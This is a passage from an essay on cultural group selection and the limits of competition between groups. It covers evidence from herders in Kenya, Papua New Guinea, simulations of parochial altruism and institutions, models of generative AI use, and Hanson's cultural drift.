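The cancer example fits the evidence well. The fox example is broadly right, but it makes the condition look stricter than it is, and Alexander allows that more complicated dynamics might sometimes save the foxes. The slow-killing virus in Benjamin Kerr's wells evolved restraint without shared rules or punishment, because local migration kept restrained strains together. Snowflake yeast also began with no way to punish cheats. Binding rules matter most where defectors can mix freely with cooperators.

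Companies are the weakest example. They rarely leave offspring, so their rules spread mainly by imitation, and an imitator may copy the wrong ones. A company can also outlast its rivals through luck or a monopoly, however badly its staff cooperate. And its members can leave. An executive who has risen through office politics can move to another company before the first one fails. Such an executive is more like a transmissible cancer than an ordinary tumour, which dies with its host. Much of the cooperation inside companies may also come from deliberate planning and from contracts that courts enforce. Alexander nevertheless expects competition to improve companies' rules over time, but says only that it might do so for universities and research funders.

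His essay is mainly about *slack*, meaning relief from competition. He imagines animals that could evolve eyes only by acquiring three parts in order. Each part raises the animal's need for food by 1 per cent, and none is useful until all three are present. Under perfect competition, an animal with only the first part always loses, so eyes never evolve. Weaker competition would give the parts time to accumulate. No individual can safely compete less on its own, but a group can have rules that let its members do so. For instance, a university that gives researchers permanent posts may get better work from them than one that counts their papers every year.

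This makes slack relevant to the erosion argument, because fierce competition between groups could preserve leisure inside them, but only as much as helps the group win. Bostrom set the same condition for communities that protect their eudaemonic agents.

### What the parts give up

Units that stop competing and become parts of one organism lose some or all of their ability to survive or reproduce on their own. Human mitochondria retain 37 genes, whereas free-living bacteria typically have thousands. Many of the other genes moved to the cell's nucleus or disappeared, and mitochondria can no longer live on their own. Honeybee workers can still lay eggs but seldom raise a son, and fire ant workers have no ovaries. The yeast cells that release a branch die in doing so.

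If leaving copies were all that mattered, a transition could still be very good for the units that become parts. Mitochondria now live in almost every animal, plant and fungus, which is probably far more success than their ancestors would have had alone. Bourrat and colleagues give a general reason, which is that over the long run the parts multiply as fast as the wholes they belong to. But this success belongs to lineages, and a cell that dies or a worker whose egg another worker has eaten gets no share of it.

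A part might also have interests besides reproduction, such as leisure or the freedom to leave. Selection between wholes does not protect these interests for their own sake. They may survive if they help the whole compete, but the whole does better without any that hinder it. The transitions are therefore excellent evidence that competition can make parts cooperate, but they give little reason to expect that it will preserve what the parts care about.

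Competition continues between wholes. When the parts of each whole are alike, nearly all the heritable variation lies between wholes, so selection acts on them instead of on the parts. The cells in each snowflake yeast cluster cooperated, while the clusters competed every day for a place at the bottom of the tube. An ant colony whose workers hardly ever fight one another can send thousands of them to destroy a neighboring colony.

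Human societies have police and courts, but people have their own children, differ genetically from their neighbours and can move between groups. Rainey thinks humans are highly unlikely ever to form colonies as bees do, but he considers unions between humans and AI systems more likely.

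## Cultural group selection in human societies

Neighbouring human groups are genetically very similar because people often move and marry between them, so selection between the groups has few genetic differences to act on. Their customs can differ much more. *Cultural group selection* is the spread of customs and institutions because groups that have them outlast or outgrow other groups, or because other groups copy them. Its advocates think it helps explain why people cooperate with thousands of strangers, most of whom they will never meet again. The second premise of the evolutionary reply, that known conditions explain much of human cooperation, depends partly on whether these advocates are right.

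### Three ways for a custom to spread

Peter Richerson and colleagues, who set out the case for the theory in 2016, distinguish three routes for cultural group selection. The first is conquest or collapse, in which a group whose customs help it feed itself, settle quarrels or win wars takes over land from groups that do these things badly. The second is migration. People leave badly run groups for better-run ones, and they or their children usually adopt the customs there. The third is copying, as when Japan modelled its army on Germany's in the 1880s, after Prussia had beaten France.

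Only the first route requires a group to disappear. A custom's fitness is the number of new followers it gains, who need not be the children of existing followers. Celibate priesthoods, for example, have lasted for centuries by recruiting new members.

### Why customs keep groups different

Suppose two villages start with opposite customs, and in every generation a tenth of each village's people come from the other. If everyone in one village and nobody in the other initially carried a certain gene, the difference in its frequency would shrink to about 1 percentage point after 20 generations. But the difference in customs can persist if children conform. If each child asks three adults at random and does what most of them do, each custom settles at 94 per cent in the village where it started and 6 per cent in the other, and stays there however long the migration continues.

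Richerson and colleagues list other forces that work in the same direction. Villagers may punish newcomers who break the local rules. Some rules, such as which side of the road to drive on, help people only if everyone nearby follows them. Learners can use dialect and dress to tell who belongs to the group and is therefore worth copying. Complicated institutions are hard for outsiders to copy, because even the people who run them cannot fully explain how they work.

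That last force also obstructs the third route, because a group cannot copy an institution it does not understand. Copying, migration and conquest also make groups more alike wherever they succeed, and how much difference remains is an empirical question.

The usual measure is F_ST, the share of a trait's total variance that lies between groups. In large groups it is nearly the same as relatedness, so Hamilton's rule becomes

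b × F_ST > c.

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath estimated F_ST between neighbouring countries, using the World Values Survey for culture and published data for genes. It averaged about 0.08 for culture and 0.005 for genes. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* reports their version of the condition, in which the group's net gain divided by the individual's cost must exceed (1 − F_ST)/F_ST. A custom could therefore spread if its benefit b were more than 12.5 times its cost c, whereas a gene would need a benefit more than 200 times its cost.

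The comparison between culture and genes looks secure, and Bownds (2009), in *Prosociality in large human groups more*, quotes a further reason for it from the same study. If victorious groups routinely absorb the people they defeat, genes mix and the genetic differences between groups stay small. But if the newcomers conform, the winners' customs spread intact. Absorption therefore weakens selection between groups on genes but can strengthen it on culture.

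The absolute figure for culture is less certain because it depends on which groups one compares. Countries have their own schools, courts and broadcasters, which can make their norms differ more than those of ethnic groups within one country. Among such ethnic groups, only 1 to 2 per cent of the variance in survey answers about norms lies between groups, and at that level the benefit would have to be 50 to 100 times the cost. Some apparent differences between groups are also gradual changes across a region, with no boundary at which two groups compete.

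### Competition among stable customs

These thresholds apply to customs that put their followers at a disadvantage within their own group. Many customs don't, because punishment can make following almost any rule the best choice for each member. The within-group term in the Price equation is then no longer negative, and competition between groups only has to select among customs that are each stable where they are common.

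For example, suppose there are two rules for lending, A and B. A person who follows A earns 3 times the share of villagers who also follow it, and one who follows B earns 2 times the share who follow B. Everyone therefore earns 3 in a village where all follow A, and 2 where all follow B. But a lone follower of A in a B village earns almost nothing, and followers of A earn more than followers of B only once more than 40 per cent of the village has adopted A. A B village therefore never switches on its own. It may switch if A villages conquer it, attract its people, or prosper so visibly that enough B villagers change together.

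In such cases a larger F_ST does not always help the better custom. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, worked out its effect for a wide range of games. In the lending example, if 30 per cent of all people follow A and are scattered at random among the villages, they earn 0.9 on average and followers of B earn 1.4, so A declines. If half the variance lies between villages, the same 30 per cent mostly live together and earn 1.95, against 1.7 for followers of B, so A spreads.

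When 90 per cent of people follow A, the effect reverses. Followers of A are ahead by 2.5 when people mix at random, but by only 1.75 when half the variance lies between villages, because the remaining followers of B then meet each other more often. Separation therefore helps a good custom get started but slows the last stage of its spread. Where people gain by doing different jobs, separation can also trap specialists among others of the same trade. A large cultural difference between two groups does not by itself show that group selection is favouring cooperation.

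### Extinct groups and expanding states

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, studied how fast conquest and collapse could change a society. They used records from New Guinea, where anthropologists had documented wars between small groups soon after European contact. Depending on the region, between about 2 and 31 per cent of groups died out each generation. Most members of a defeated group usually survived and scattered to live with friends and relatives elsewhere.

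Suppose that only groups without some useful custom die out, and that the survivors divide the empty land in proportion to their numbers. At an extinction rate of 10 per cent per generation, the custom takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years, to spread from a tenth of groups to nine-tenths. At 20 per cent it takes about 500 years. Soltis and his co-authors estimated a similar 500 to 1,000 years for the spread of a single custom. This is faster than genetic evolution usually is, but too slow to explain changes that took a few decades, which require copying, migration or deliberate reform.

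In 2013 Peter Turchin and colleagues published a simulation of how states grew across Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. They divided the land into squares 100 kilometres across, and each farming square began as a separate small society. Societies could gain customs and institutions that hold large populations together, but these were a burden to maintain and tended to decay. Societies that had more of them won more wars, and the winners sometimes imposed their culture on the losers. Cavalry and other military technology spread from the Eurasian steppe and made war more intense wherever it arrived.

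The simulation accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in where large states actually stood. When the researchers ran it without the spread of military technology from the steppe, this fell to 16 per cent. The match suggests that war strongly influenced where large states formed. It is less informative about how, because the model assumes that unifying institutions spread by winning wars, and the researchers compared its output with maps of states, not with records of the institutions. The map would look much the same if rulers conquered their neighbours first and then built bureaucracies to tax them.

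### Whether this is selection at all

In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) thinks that accounts like these use Darwin's vocabulary without his theory. He accepts that natural selection could apply to groups if they split into daughter groups that inherited the parent's traits, and if new traits arose blindly. But he argues that human groups do not behave this way. The Roman Empire got bigger rather than splitting into a growing number of similar empires. People call monotheistic religions successful because they have many followers and much wealth, not because they have split into the largest number of religions. And leaders invent institutions on purpose. In his view, calling this history "selection" adds no more than saying that touch-tone phones replaced dial phones through "telephone selection".

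Each point has some force, but none is decisive. The Roman Empire is indeed a poor example of groups leaving daughter groups, but groups can undergo selection without leaving any, as the two groups of 100 did when they contributed individuals to a common pool. If the unit is the custom, we can count the people or communities that follow it. Copying is often patchy, as Carlos Santana and colleagues pointed out in 2016 with the example of religions that blend old and new beliefs. That makes inheritance less faithful, and group selection may not explain why one trait crossed over and another did not.

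The Price equation makes no assumption about where new variants come from, so it also applies to institutions that people design. Planned institutions can still compete, and their planners often misjudge what will work. But the better the planners are, the less selection explains. Thomas Currie and colleagues found some evidence for gradual change when they reconstructed the political history of Austronesian-speaking societies from a family tree of their languages. In the model that fitted best, political complexity rose and fell one step at a time. If leaders had regularly redesigned their societies from scratch, larger jumps should have been common.

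Pinker also argues that if selection between groups had shaped people's genes, people should sacrifice themselves for the group spontaneously and without reward, as readily as parents love their children. If selection had mainly acted on individuals, sacrifice should instead come from conscription, payment or manipulation. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya who raid their neighbours for cattle, fit the second prediction at least in part. Warriors who show cowardice on a raid can expect their age-mates to beat and fine them.

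This is a problem for the view that group selection made people altruists by instinct, but not for cultural group selection, which can work through customs that put cooperation in each person's interest. Pinker grants that a group able to coerce a steady supply of suicide attackers might expand at the expense of others. His disagreement with the theory's advocates about customs is therefore largely over whether "selection" is the right word. The word is justified if the theory predicts something that historians would not have expected anyway.

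### Herders in Kenya

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, tested one prediction of cultural group selection. If competition between cultural groups shapes norms, those norms should favour people who share them. People should therefore think it right to cooperate with strangers from culturally similar groups and be less concerned about strangers from culturally different ones.

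Researchers studied four herding peoples, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, who compete for pasture and water and raid one another's livestock. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as marriage, crime and raiding. Cultural F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, ranged from 0.002 to 0.058 between clans or territorial sections of the same people, and from 0.087 to 0.215 between peoples. The largest genetic F_ST in a recent study of 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Congo was 0.002.

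Participants also judged 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing cattle. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group, depending on the participant. As F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would endorse cooperating fell by nearly half. Differences in norms about raiding predicted the answers best, which makes sense if raids help decide which groups keep their herds.

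The main difficulty is that cultural difference and geographic distance had a correlation of 0.93, so statistical analysis can barely separate their effects. Handley and Mathew answer that norms about raiding correlate less with distance (0.63) yet predict cooperation best. That helps, but it does not address the possibility that peoples who get along come to share customs, rather than the reverse. The study also recorded what participants thought was right, which may differ from what they would actually do, for example at a well in a drought.

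Contrary to the pattern, the Rendille endorsed helping the Samburu more often than helping Rendille of another clan, who are culturally closer to them. The Rendille are a small, militarily weak people who depend on the friendship of the stronger Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that elders may have worked out this norm by deliberation.

### Self-interest and local conditions

If the Rendille could do that, perhaps most norms arise the same way. Manvir Singh, Richard Wrangham and Luke Glowacki argued in 2017 that people design and enforce rules that serve their own interests, and that powerful people get more of what they want. This account does not require selection between groups. The cognitive scientist Nicolas Baumard made a similar point in a comment on Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* (2009). The political scientist Elinor Ostrom had just won a Nobel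 prize for showing how communities manage shared pastures and fisheries through rules, monitoring and penalties. Baumard asked why group selection should be added to the explanation if institutions can make selfish people cooperate.

Handley and Mathew reply that self-interest explains why rules exist better than it explains whom they protect. In one part of Turkana territory, raiding causes about half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. A norm against raiding anyone would save many lives. Turkana norms instead protect nearly a million other Turkana, most of them strangers, and encourage raids on neighbouring peoples whose pastures overlap with Turkana pastures.

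This argument works well against the idea that people simply adopt whatever rule would benefit them most, but less well against the idea that they adopt the beneficial rules they can enforce. A herder may want peace with the Samburu but have no way to punish a Samburu who breaks it, or a young Turkana who gains cattle and standing from a raid. Rules may stop where enforcement stops, and enforcement is easier among people who share a language and customs. Self-interest and cultural group selection would then predict the same boundary.

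In *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism*, Zandee, Waring and Ringsmuth (2026) simulated people who harvest a renewable resource and inherit rules or copy them from one another. The rules cover who belongs to the group, who may use the resource, and whether to monitor other users. Individual selection always favoured overharvesting. But when each neighbourhood had its own resource, group selection led to the dominance of groups that combined restraint with rules like those Ostrom described. When everyone shared a single resource, the population always collapsed. Group selection can therefore explain where good institutions come from, which Baumard's answer takes for granted. However, the simulated people do not deliberate, so the model cannot show that real communities needed group selection to find good institutions.

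Shanta Lamba and Ruth Mace raised a different problem in 2011. Researchers had compared cooperation across societies by running the same games in each, usually in one community per society, and had attributed the differences to culture. Lamba and Mace ran a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot, in 16 villages of a single people, the Pahari Korwa of central India. They also let villagers decide how much salt to take from a common supply. The villages differed about as much as whole societies had in the earlier work. Village and individual characteristics, such as population size, age and number of friends, accounted for part of the variation.

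Their result is a strong reason not to assume that a difference between two communities is cultural. Norms may still matter, since local conditions explained only part of the variation and villages can have norms of their own. Handley and Mathew avoided that mistake by sampling at least two clans from each people, and they found much smaller differences within peoples than between them. But they measured stated norms, which may well be more uniform than conduct. If cooperation rises and falls with village size, groups will not pass on their level of cooperation reliably, and selection between them will have less effect.

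### Firms and laboratory groups

The evidence so far comes from comparing groups that already differ. A stronger test would be to change the amount of competition and see whether cooperation changes too. Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele attempted this in 2018, with firms as the competing groups. In American survey data, people who worked in more competitive industries were more likely to say that most people can be trusted, and trust rose in states where competition increased. In German surveys that followed the same people for years, those who moved into more competitive industries became more trusting. Trust also rose among laboratory volunteers when the researchers placed them in groups that faced stronger competition. Handley and Mathew consider this the most direct support for cultural group selection so far.

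This is surprising, because the erosion argument implies that a cut-throat industry would make its workers more suspicious. The likely explanation is that a firm under pressure cannot tolerate colleagues who shirk or sabotage each other, so people who work there get used to reliable behaviour.

*Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports a laboratory experiment with a similar outcome. The groups in its public goods game changed every round, so players could not build relationships. Competition between groups still increased contributions sharply, even though it was only as strong as the competition within them. Average earnings rose as well. When players punish each other instead, they often spend more on punishment than they gain from the extra cooperation.

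These experiments show that competition between groups can make people cooperate, but something other than selection could be the cause. A laboratory session is too short for customs to die out or spread from winners to losers. The players see that their own payoff depends on the group's success, and they adjust their behavior. Workers may do the same. Although the German data do not show that less cooperative firms failed, they fit the theory better, because someone who changes industry and becomes more trusting may have learned the customs of firms that survived.

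### Repeated dealings and group competition together

The debate has tended to treat repeated dealings and group competition as rival explanations for why people are kind to strangers. One explanation is that human psychology evolved in small groups, where almost any meeting might be the first of many, and the other is that cooperative groups replaced uncooperative ones. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) models each process separately and then both together. The simulations used 40 groups of 24 individuals under 936 combinations of conditions, with 50 populations for each combination.

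In the game, two players each receive an endowment. The first can give any part of it to the second, the second can give any part of hers in return, and the experimenters double both gifts. Players can therefore cooperate to varying degrees. *Escalators* give a little more than they got, so two of them end up giving everything. *De-escalators* give a little less and end up giving nothing. *Ambiguous reciprocators* fall in between, responding to small gifts with larger ones and to large gifts with smaller ones.

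Repeated interaction alone produced cooperation that did not last, and a numerical example shows why. Suppose the endowment is 1. A strict escalator gives 0.2 to a partner who gave nothing, 1 to a partner who gave everything, and an amount that rises linearly in between. A lenient escalator gives 0.8 and 1 in the same two cases. In a group of only these two kinds, everyone gives everything and earns 2 per round, so selection favors neither and lenient escalators can become common by chance.

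An ambiguous reciprocator gives 0.3 when its partner gives nothing and 0.7 when its partner gives everything. In a long game, this player earns about 1.74 per round against a strict escalator, which is worse than 2, but about 2.20 against a lenient one. Once lenient escalators are common, ambiguous players spread, and de-escalators then displace them. The same weakness lets tit-for-two-tats drift into a population of tit-for-tat players. The collapse still happened when games lasted 1,000 rounds instead of 100, when gifts were worth four times as much to the recipient, and when the model allowed for mistakes.

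Group competition alone did little better. In those simulations every game was played once, and cooperation became established only if few individuals could migrate, the richer group was very likely to win, and migration came before the game. If migration came after the game, migrants took the gains from cooperation with them, and the group they left was no richer when it had to compete. Cooperative groups also lost their advantage if they kept competing against their own descendants.

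When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated interactions with competition between groups, cooperation within groups often rose far above the sum of what each process produced separately. This happened under many conditions where neither process worked alone, including high migration. Repeated interactions made cooperation profitable within a group, and competition removed groups in which cooperation had begun to decline. Small differences between groups were enough. Only about 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in strategies lay between groups, which is less than Handley and Mathew found between Kenyan peoples and about what they found between the most dissimilar clans.

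The combined model also predicted that people would start generously and escalate with members of their own group, but start low and de-escalate with members of other groups. Efferson and colleagues looked for this pattern among the Ngenika and Perepka, two farming peoples in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea. The two lived about 30 kilometres apart and had no memory of fighting each other.

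Each player received five kina, about half of a good day's wage, and knew only which people the partner belonged to. First movers gave much more to their own people. The odds of a larger gift were about six times as high as with an outsider. Second movers stated in advance how they would answer every possible gift. They escalated with their own people and de-escalated with the others, as the combined model predicted. The models with only one of the processes did not reliably produce this pattern. (Researchers have since run a version of the test with language models, which a later section describes.)

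The simulations are strong evidence that the two processes can support each other. The claim that repeated interactions cannot sustain cooperation on their own is less general than it sounds, because the simulated players could not leave a bad partner or check a reputation, and either option can help to sustain cooperation. The experiment involved only two peoples, and players raised with a norm of generosity towards their own people would have behaved the same way. Its results match the combined model's prediction but do not show whether genes or upbringing produced the behaviour.

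### How far the second premise holds

The premise holds in the sense that human cooperation depends heavily on conditions that the theories identify. People help those who can repay them, care about their reputations, and punish cheats. Their norms often cover roughly the people who share their customs, and they contribute more to their group when it has rivals.

Richerson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet say how important competition between groups has been compared with the other processes, and most of the evidence they collected is qualitative. Deliberate rule-making probably explains much of what cultural group selection would also explain. Human history therefore supports the evolutionary reply as an example of cooperation growing under competition, but the growth cannot be attributed to competition alone. Much of it depended on people who could recognise a good rule,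 had some reason to want it, and could enforce it.

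## Limits of competition between groups: outsiders, weak boundaries and the global level

Turkana norms protect other Turkana and encourage raids on neighbouring groups. Competition between groups can reward both the protection and the raiding, because a group's success depends on how well it does relative to its rivals. If only two groups compete, either gains about as much by cutting the other's output by 9 per cent as by raising its own by 10 per cent. With many rivals, harming one also benefits all the others, so the attacker gains less.

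### Altruism that comes with hostility

*The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) models how kindness to insiders and hostility to outsiders might evolve together. It defines a *parochial altruist* as someone who makes personal sacrifices to help group members and is hostile to everyone else.

Their simulated population has 20 groups of 26 adults, and a quarter of the people move to another group in each generation. They chose these figures to resemble foragers before about 7,000 years ago. One gene determines whether a person is altruistic, and another determines whether they are tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. Each altruist gives up 0.01 to add 0.02 to a pot that the whole group shares. Tolerant people gain from trade when two groups meet peacefully, by up to 0.026 each if everyone in the other group is tolerant. Within a group, selection therefore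 works against altruism and, in peacetime, even more strongly against hostility.

War changes the outcome. Groups with many hostile members are likely to quarrel, but a quarrel leads to fighting only if one side is clearly stronger. Only parochial altruists fight, since the others either are not hostile to outsiders or refuse to risk death for the group. If one group has 16 fighters and the other 11, a quarrel leads to war 19 per cent of the time, and the war kills 14 per cent of the fighters on each side. If the stronger side wins, it also kills nearly half of the losing group's survivors, and the winners' children replace all the dead.

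The population spends most of its time in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people are tolerant and not altruistic, 4 per cent are parochial altruists, and 24 per cent of meetings between groups are hostile. In the warlike state, two-thirds are parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings are hostile. A switch in either direction can take fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

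Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders spreads without the other. Tolerant altruists contribute to their group but conquer no territory, and hostile people who aren't altruists lose trade and don't fight. A parochial altruist, who has both traits, would leave more offspring as another type, even counting a share of the spoils. Parochial altruists still spread because evenly matched groups avoid war. The groups they defeat therefore contain mostly people of other types, so war itself creates the assortment that their altruism needs to spread.

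The resource-harvesting simulation by Zandee and colleagues produced a similar pattern. Its simulated people could attack nobody, every neighbour, or only neighbours with a different group marker. Those who attacked everyone soon died out, because fighting used up their energy and killed many of them. Attacking only outsiders became the dominant policy, and selection between groups drove its spread.

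### How common ancestral war was

In the warlike state, war kills 3.6 per cent of Choi and Bowles's simulated population in each generation. They compare this with Bowles's earlier estimate from archaeological and ethnographic records, which was more than three times as high. In 2009 Bowles estimated that war caused about 14 per cent of adult deaths on average, both at a set of archaeological sites and in a set of foraging societies that anthropologists had described.

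Critics dispute both kinds of evidence. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson argued in 2013 that lists of violent archaeological sites are not a fair sample, because they leave out the many sites with little or no sign of war. In the same year Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg reviewed 148 killings in 21 societies of mobile foragers. A lone individual committed more than half of them. Nearly two-thirds arose from accidents, disputes between families, executions within the group, or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman.

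The model would still work if the true death rate were only a third of Bowles's estimate. Fry and Söderberg's finding is a more serious problem, because a high rate of killing supports the model only if groups fought and replaced one another, and personal quarrels don't have that effect. How often ancient groups replaced one another is uncertain. Choi and Bowles also acknowledge that nobody has found the genes their model assumes, and that teaching can redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

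### Rivalry without war

Customs can also spread without killing, when people copy successful groups or move to them. Choi and Bowles's model contains no copying, and they deliberately left out migration towards better-off groups to make the role of war clear. A prosperous group in the model can grow only by conquest. The result therefore shows that war could have spread altruism, but not that war was necessary. Collins, in *Conflict and social evolution*, quotes Bowles as expecting conflict to remain important for human progress, but not necessarily with the violence and bigotry of the past.

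Trade and alliances also give groups a stake in one another's success. A group that buys its neighbours' grain harms itself by burning their fields. But Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024) argue in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene* that trade appears where both sides gain from it and can harm third parties unless someone regulates it. They consider the growth of global trade a main cause of today's environmental crises. Copying between groups is no safer, because it spreads whatever makes groups succeed, including better armies.

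Whether competition between groups rewards kindness or harm depends on what allows a group to win. Waring and colleagues cite markets and competitions for research grants as peaceful rivalry that produces things people want. Firms usually compete by serving customers rather than destroying each other's factories, but only because courts and police prevent such attacks. Peaceful competition therefore depends on rules that bind all the competitors. Groups of AI systems would need such rules too, especially if they treated humans as outsiders.

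### Groups that stay different

Peaceful copying also makes groups more alike, but selection between groups depends on their differences. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates how much separation between groups a useful custom might require. Its example is generative AI, which produces text, images or music on request. Some people use it as a *substitute*, letting it do most of their creative work. Others use it as a *complement*, asking it for suggestions but doing most of the work themselves.

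In each generation of the simulation, learners try to match the most skilled person they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass this teacher and become the next generation's teachers. The simulation draws each learner's skill from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail that describes the best of several attempts. The curve peaks at the teacher's skill minus an error α, and β measures its spread.

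AI makes learning more accurate but also makes the results more alike, so it reduces both numbers. In one comparison α is 1 and β is 0.5 without AI. Using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 5 per cent, while using it as a substitute cuts both by half. If 1,000 people share the same teacher and the same habit, their skills relative to the teacher's are, on average:

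| | Typical learner | Best of 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| **No AI** | −0.71 | +2.74 |
| **AI as complement** | −0.53 | +2.76 |
| **AI as substitute** | −0.36 | +1.37 |

Typical learners do best with the substitute, so it spreads among people who copy the habits of more successful neighbours. But a group progresses only as fast as its best learner, who gains half as much with the substitute. With N learners, the best one exceeds the teacher by an average of

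β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

This depends heavily on the spread, because a wide spread gives a large group a few exceptional learners. In simulations that started with 10 per cent of people using AI, populations with the substitute led at first, but those with the complement overtook them after 18 generations.

Zhong and colleagues then divided 1,000 people into three groups. One group started without AI, one with 10 per cent complement users and one with 10 per cent substitute users. People learned skills only within their own group but could also copy habits of AI use from other groups. With probability G₁, they looked only within their own group for a habit to copy. When G₁ was 0, the substitute took over everywhere. In a run with G₁ at 0.85, the complement slowly spread to all three groups. In another setting, which the researchers ran 100 times, the complement spread across the population only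 when G₁ was above about 0.9.

A strong boundary helps because it gives the complement group time to pull ahead before the substitute invades. But the boundary must not be complete, because if G₁ were 1, no other group could copy the better habit.

In the settings for the run at 0.85, the paper lists the same gain in accuracy for both habits, although its model assumes that the substitute is more accurate. With those numbers, the complement would be better for individuals too, so the boundary would not be needed. The identical values are probably a misprint, because the substitute won when there were no boundaries.

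When the threshold is 0.9, using AI as a complement cuts the error by 20 per cent and the spread by 50 per cent. The formula then implies that a group without AI, if it progressed at all, would progress faster than a group using AI in either way. Competition between groups therefore favoured the better of the two ways of using AI, but not the best option for the group.

Zhong and colleagues say that their model lacks strong empirical validation. Experiments and surveys suggest that AI makes people's work more alike, but nobody has measured its effect on skill over generations. The model also assumes that the effects of AI stay fixed. Newer systems might increase the variety of ideas, or people might learn so much faster with AI that the loss of variety matters little.

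The thresholds shouldn't be taken as estimates for real societies, but the mechanism applies more generally. If a habit benefits individuals immediately and harms their group only later, it can spread across a weak boundary before the harm is visible. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping organisations distinct and training a variety of specialised AI models. But a boundary strong enough to protect a good custom also makes it easier to tell insiders from outsiders, so stronger boundaries could make parochialism worse.

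### One planet and no rival

For a global problem such as climate change, there is no other group to compete with. Waring and colleagues argue that selection could produce customs for looking after a whole planet only if there were a population of planet-wide societies, each with its own planet. "The problem is we have only one patch," they write. *Evolution and sustainability* calls this the "one planet problem".

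Competition between countries works against global restraint. Suppose cutting emissions costs a country 1 unit and benefits the world by 5, of which the country receives a fiftieth, or 0.1. Its rivals share the rest, so the country is in the same position as an altruist within a group.

Waring and colleagues expect the process to be even faster among companies. There are about 200 nations, which last roughly 250 years each, and some 300 million companies, which last less than 20 years on average. Unlike a nation, a company has no territory to look after and can move on. They also found that emissions per person are higher in more developed countries, and that total emissions are higher in companies with more revenue. They think this probably reflects selection for higher emissions. The company figures are weak evidence, since a bigger company usually has both more revenue and more emissions.

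Selection between groups also failed in Zandee and colleagues' simulation when everyone shared a single resource. It worked against restrained harvesting in 71 per cent of the measured intervals, and selection within groups did so in 78 per cent. The populations collapsed after an average of 123 steps.

When each neighbourhood had its own resource, 98 per cent of populations lasted all 1,000 steps. During the first half of the simulation, selection between groups favoured restraint in 96 per cent of intervals. But this process required many deaths. The population's total mass peaked at about step 25 and fell to 40 per cent of that peak by step 100, because those who overharvested ruined their surroundings and died. Restrained harvesters then slowly spread into the empty land as it recovered. If the whole planet's resource fails, no survivors remain elsewhere to repopulate the land.

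### Hanson's cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that cultures now have too few rivals. In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, he argues that selection must first keep things from getting worse. Circumstances change and customs drift, so selection works only if some cultures happen to suit the new circumstances and can spread. The outcome depends on how fast circumstances change, how fast customs drift, how many cultures there are, and how much a culture loses by getting things wrong.

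According to Hanson, all four were favourable in 1700. Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with about a thousand people, lived close to the edge of survival. Neighbours soon absorbed any culture that adopted a harmful marriage custom. Technology changed slowly, and people tried to live as their parents had. Nation-building then merged these cultures into one or two hundred, often by force, and over the past century the world's elites have come to share a single culture on many important matters. Circumstances and customs now change much faster, while peace and wealth protect cultures from the consequences of their mistakes.

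He calls the result *cultural drift* and sees falling birth rates as a symptom. He expects a shrinking population to halt innovation.

A simple calculation shows why the number of cultures could matter. Suppose each culture has a 90 per cent chance of going badly wrong over some period, independently of the others. With 100 cultures, the chance that they all go wrong is less than 1 in 30,000, compared with 90 per cent if there is only one.

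But cultures can become fewer because selection is working. People copy customs that seem to make others healthy and rich, and millions migrate to live under them. Firms, cities and religions also still differ in many ways. Hanson accepts this, and is mainly concerned with rules that nearly everyone must share. For example, almost every country forbids payment for kidneys, with Iran the exception, so the world has little chance to learn whether allowing it would be better.

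It is less clear why drift is bad. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* follows the steps but describes becoming "confused" about why Hanson considers the result a problem. Having fewer children lowers fitness, but people may prefer smaller families. Bostrom even thought that human values survive partly because people have fewer children than they could. Hanson worries about too little selection, while the erosion argument concerns too much, so relieving one problem may worsen the other. Still, if the whole world follows a single set of rules, no society can learn from the failures of neighbours with different rules. This is also a drawback of Bostrom's singleton, a world order without rivals.

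### Agreement in place of selection

People can sometimes change a bad rule before it ruins them. In *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, Richerson, Boyd and Efferson (2024) distinguish blind forces, such as natural selection, from agentic ones, in which people choose. All three have helped develop the theory of cultural group selection, but they do not look to such selection to solve global problems. They write that competition between planets might in principle solve these problems, though the losers would suffer terribly. They want people to use collective choice to escape natural selection.

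Their own examples show how hard this is. They credit the League of Nations and the United Nations with some success in preventing war, though far from complete, and call the results of the UN climate convention inadequate so far. In their simple model of politics, reformers and defenders of the existing rules compete for support, and influential people count for more. Rules can then stay the same for years while opinion shifts, and change suddenly once the reformers have the balance of power. Polls suggest majority public support for action on climate change, but in their view the fossil fuel industry and its supporters are still strong enough to block anything beyond gradual steps.

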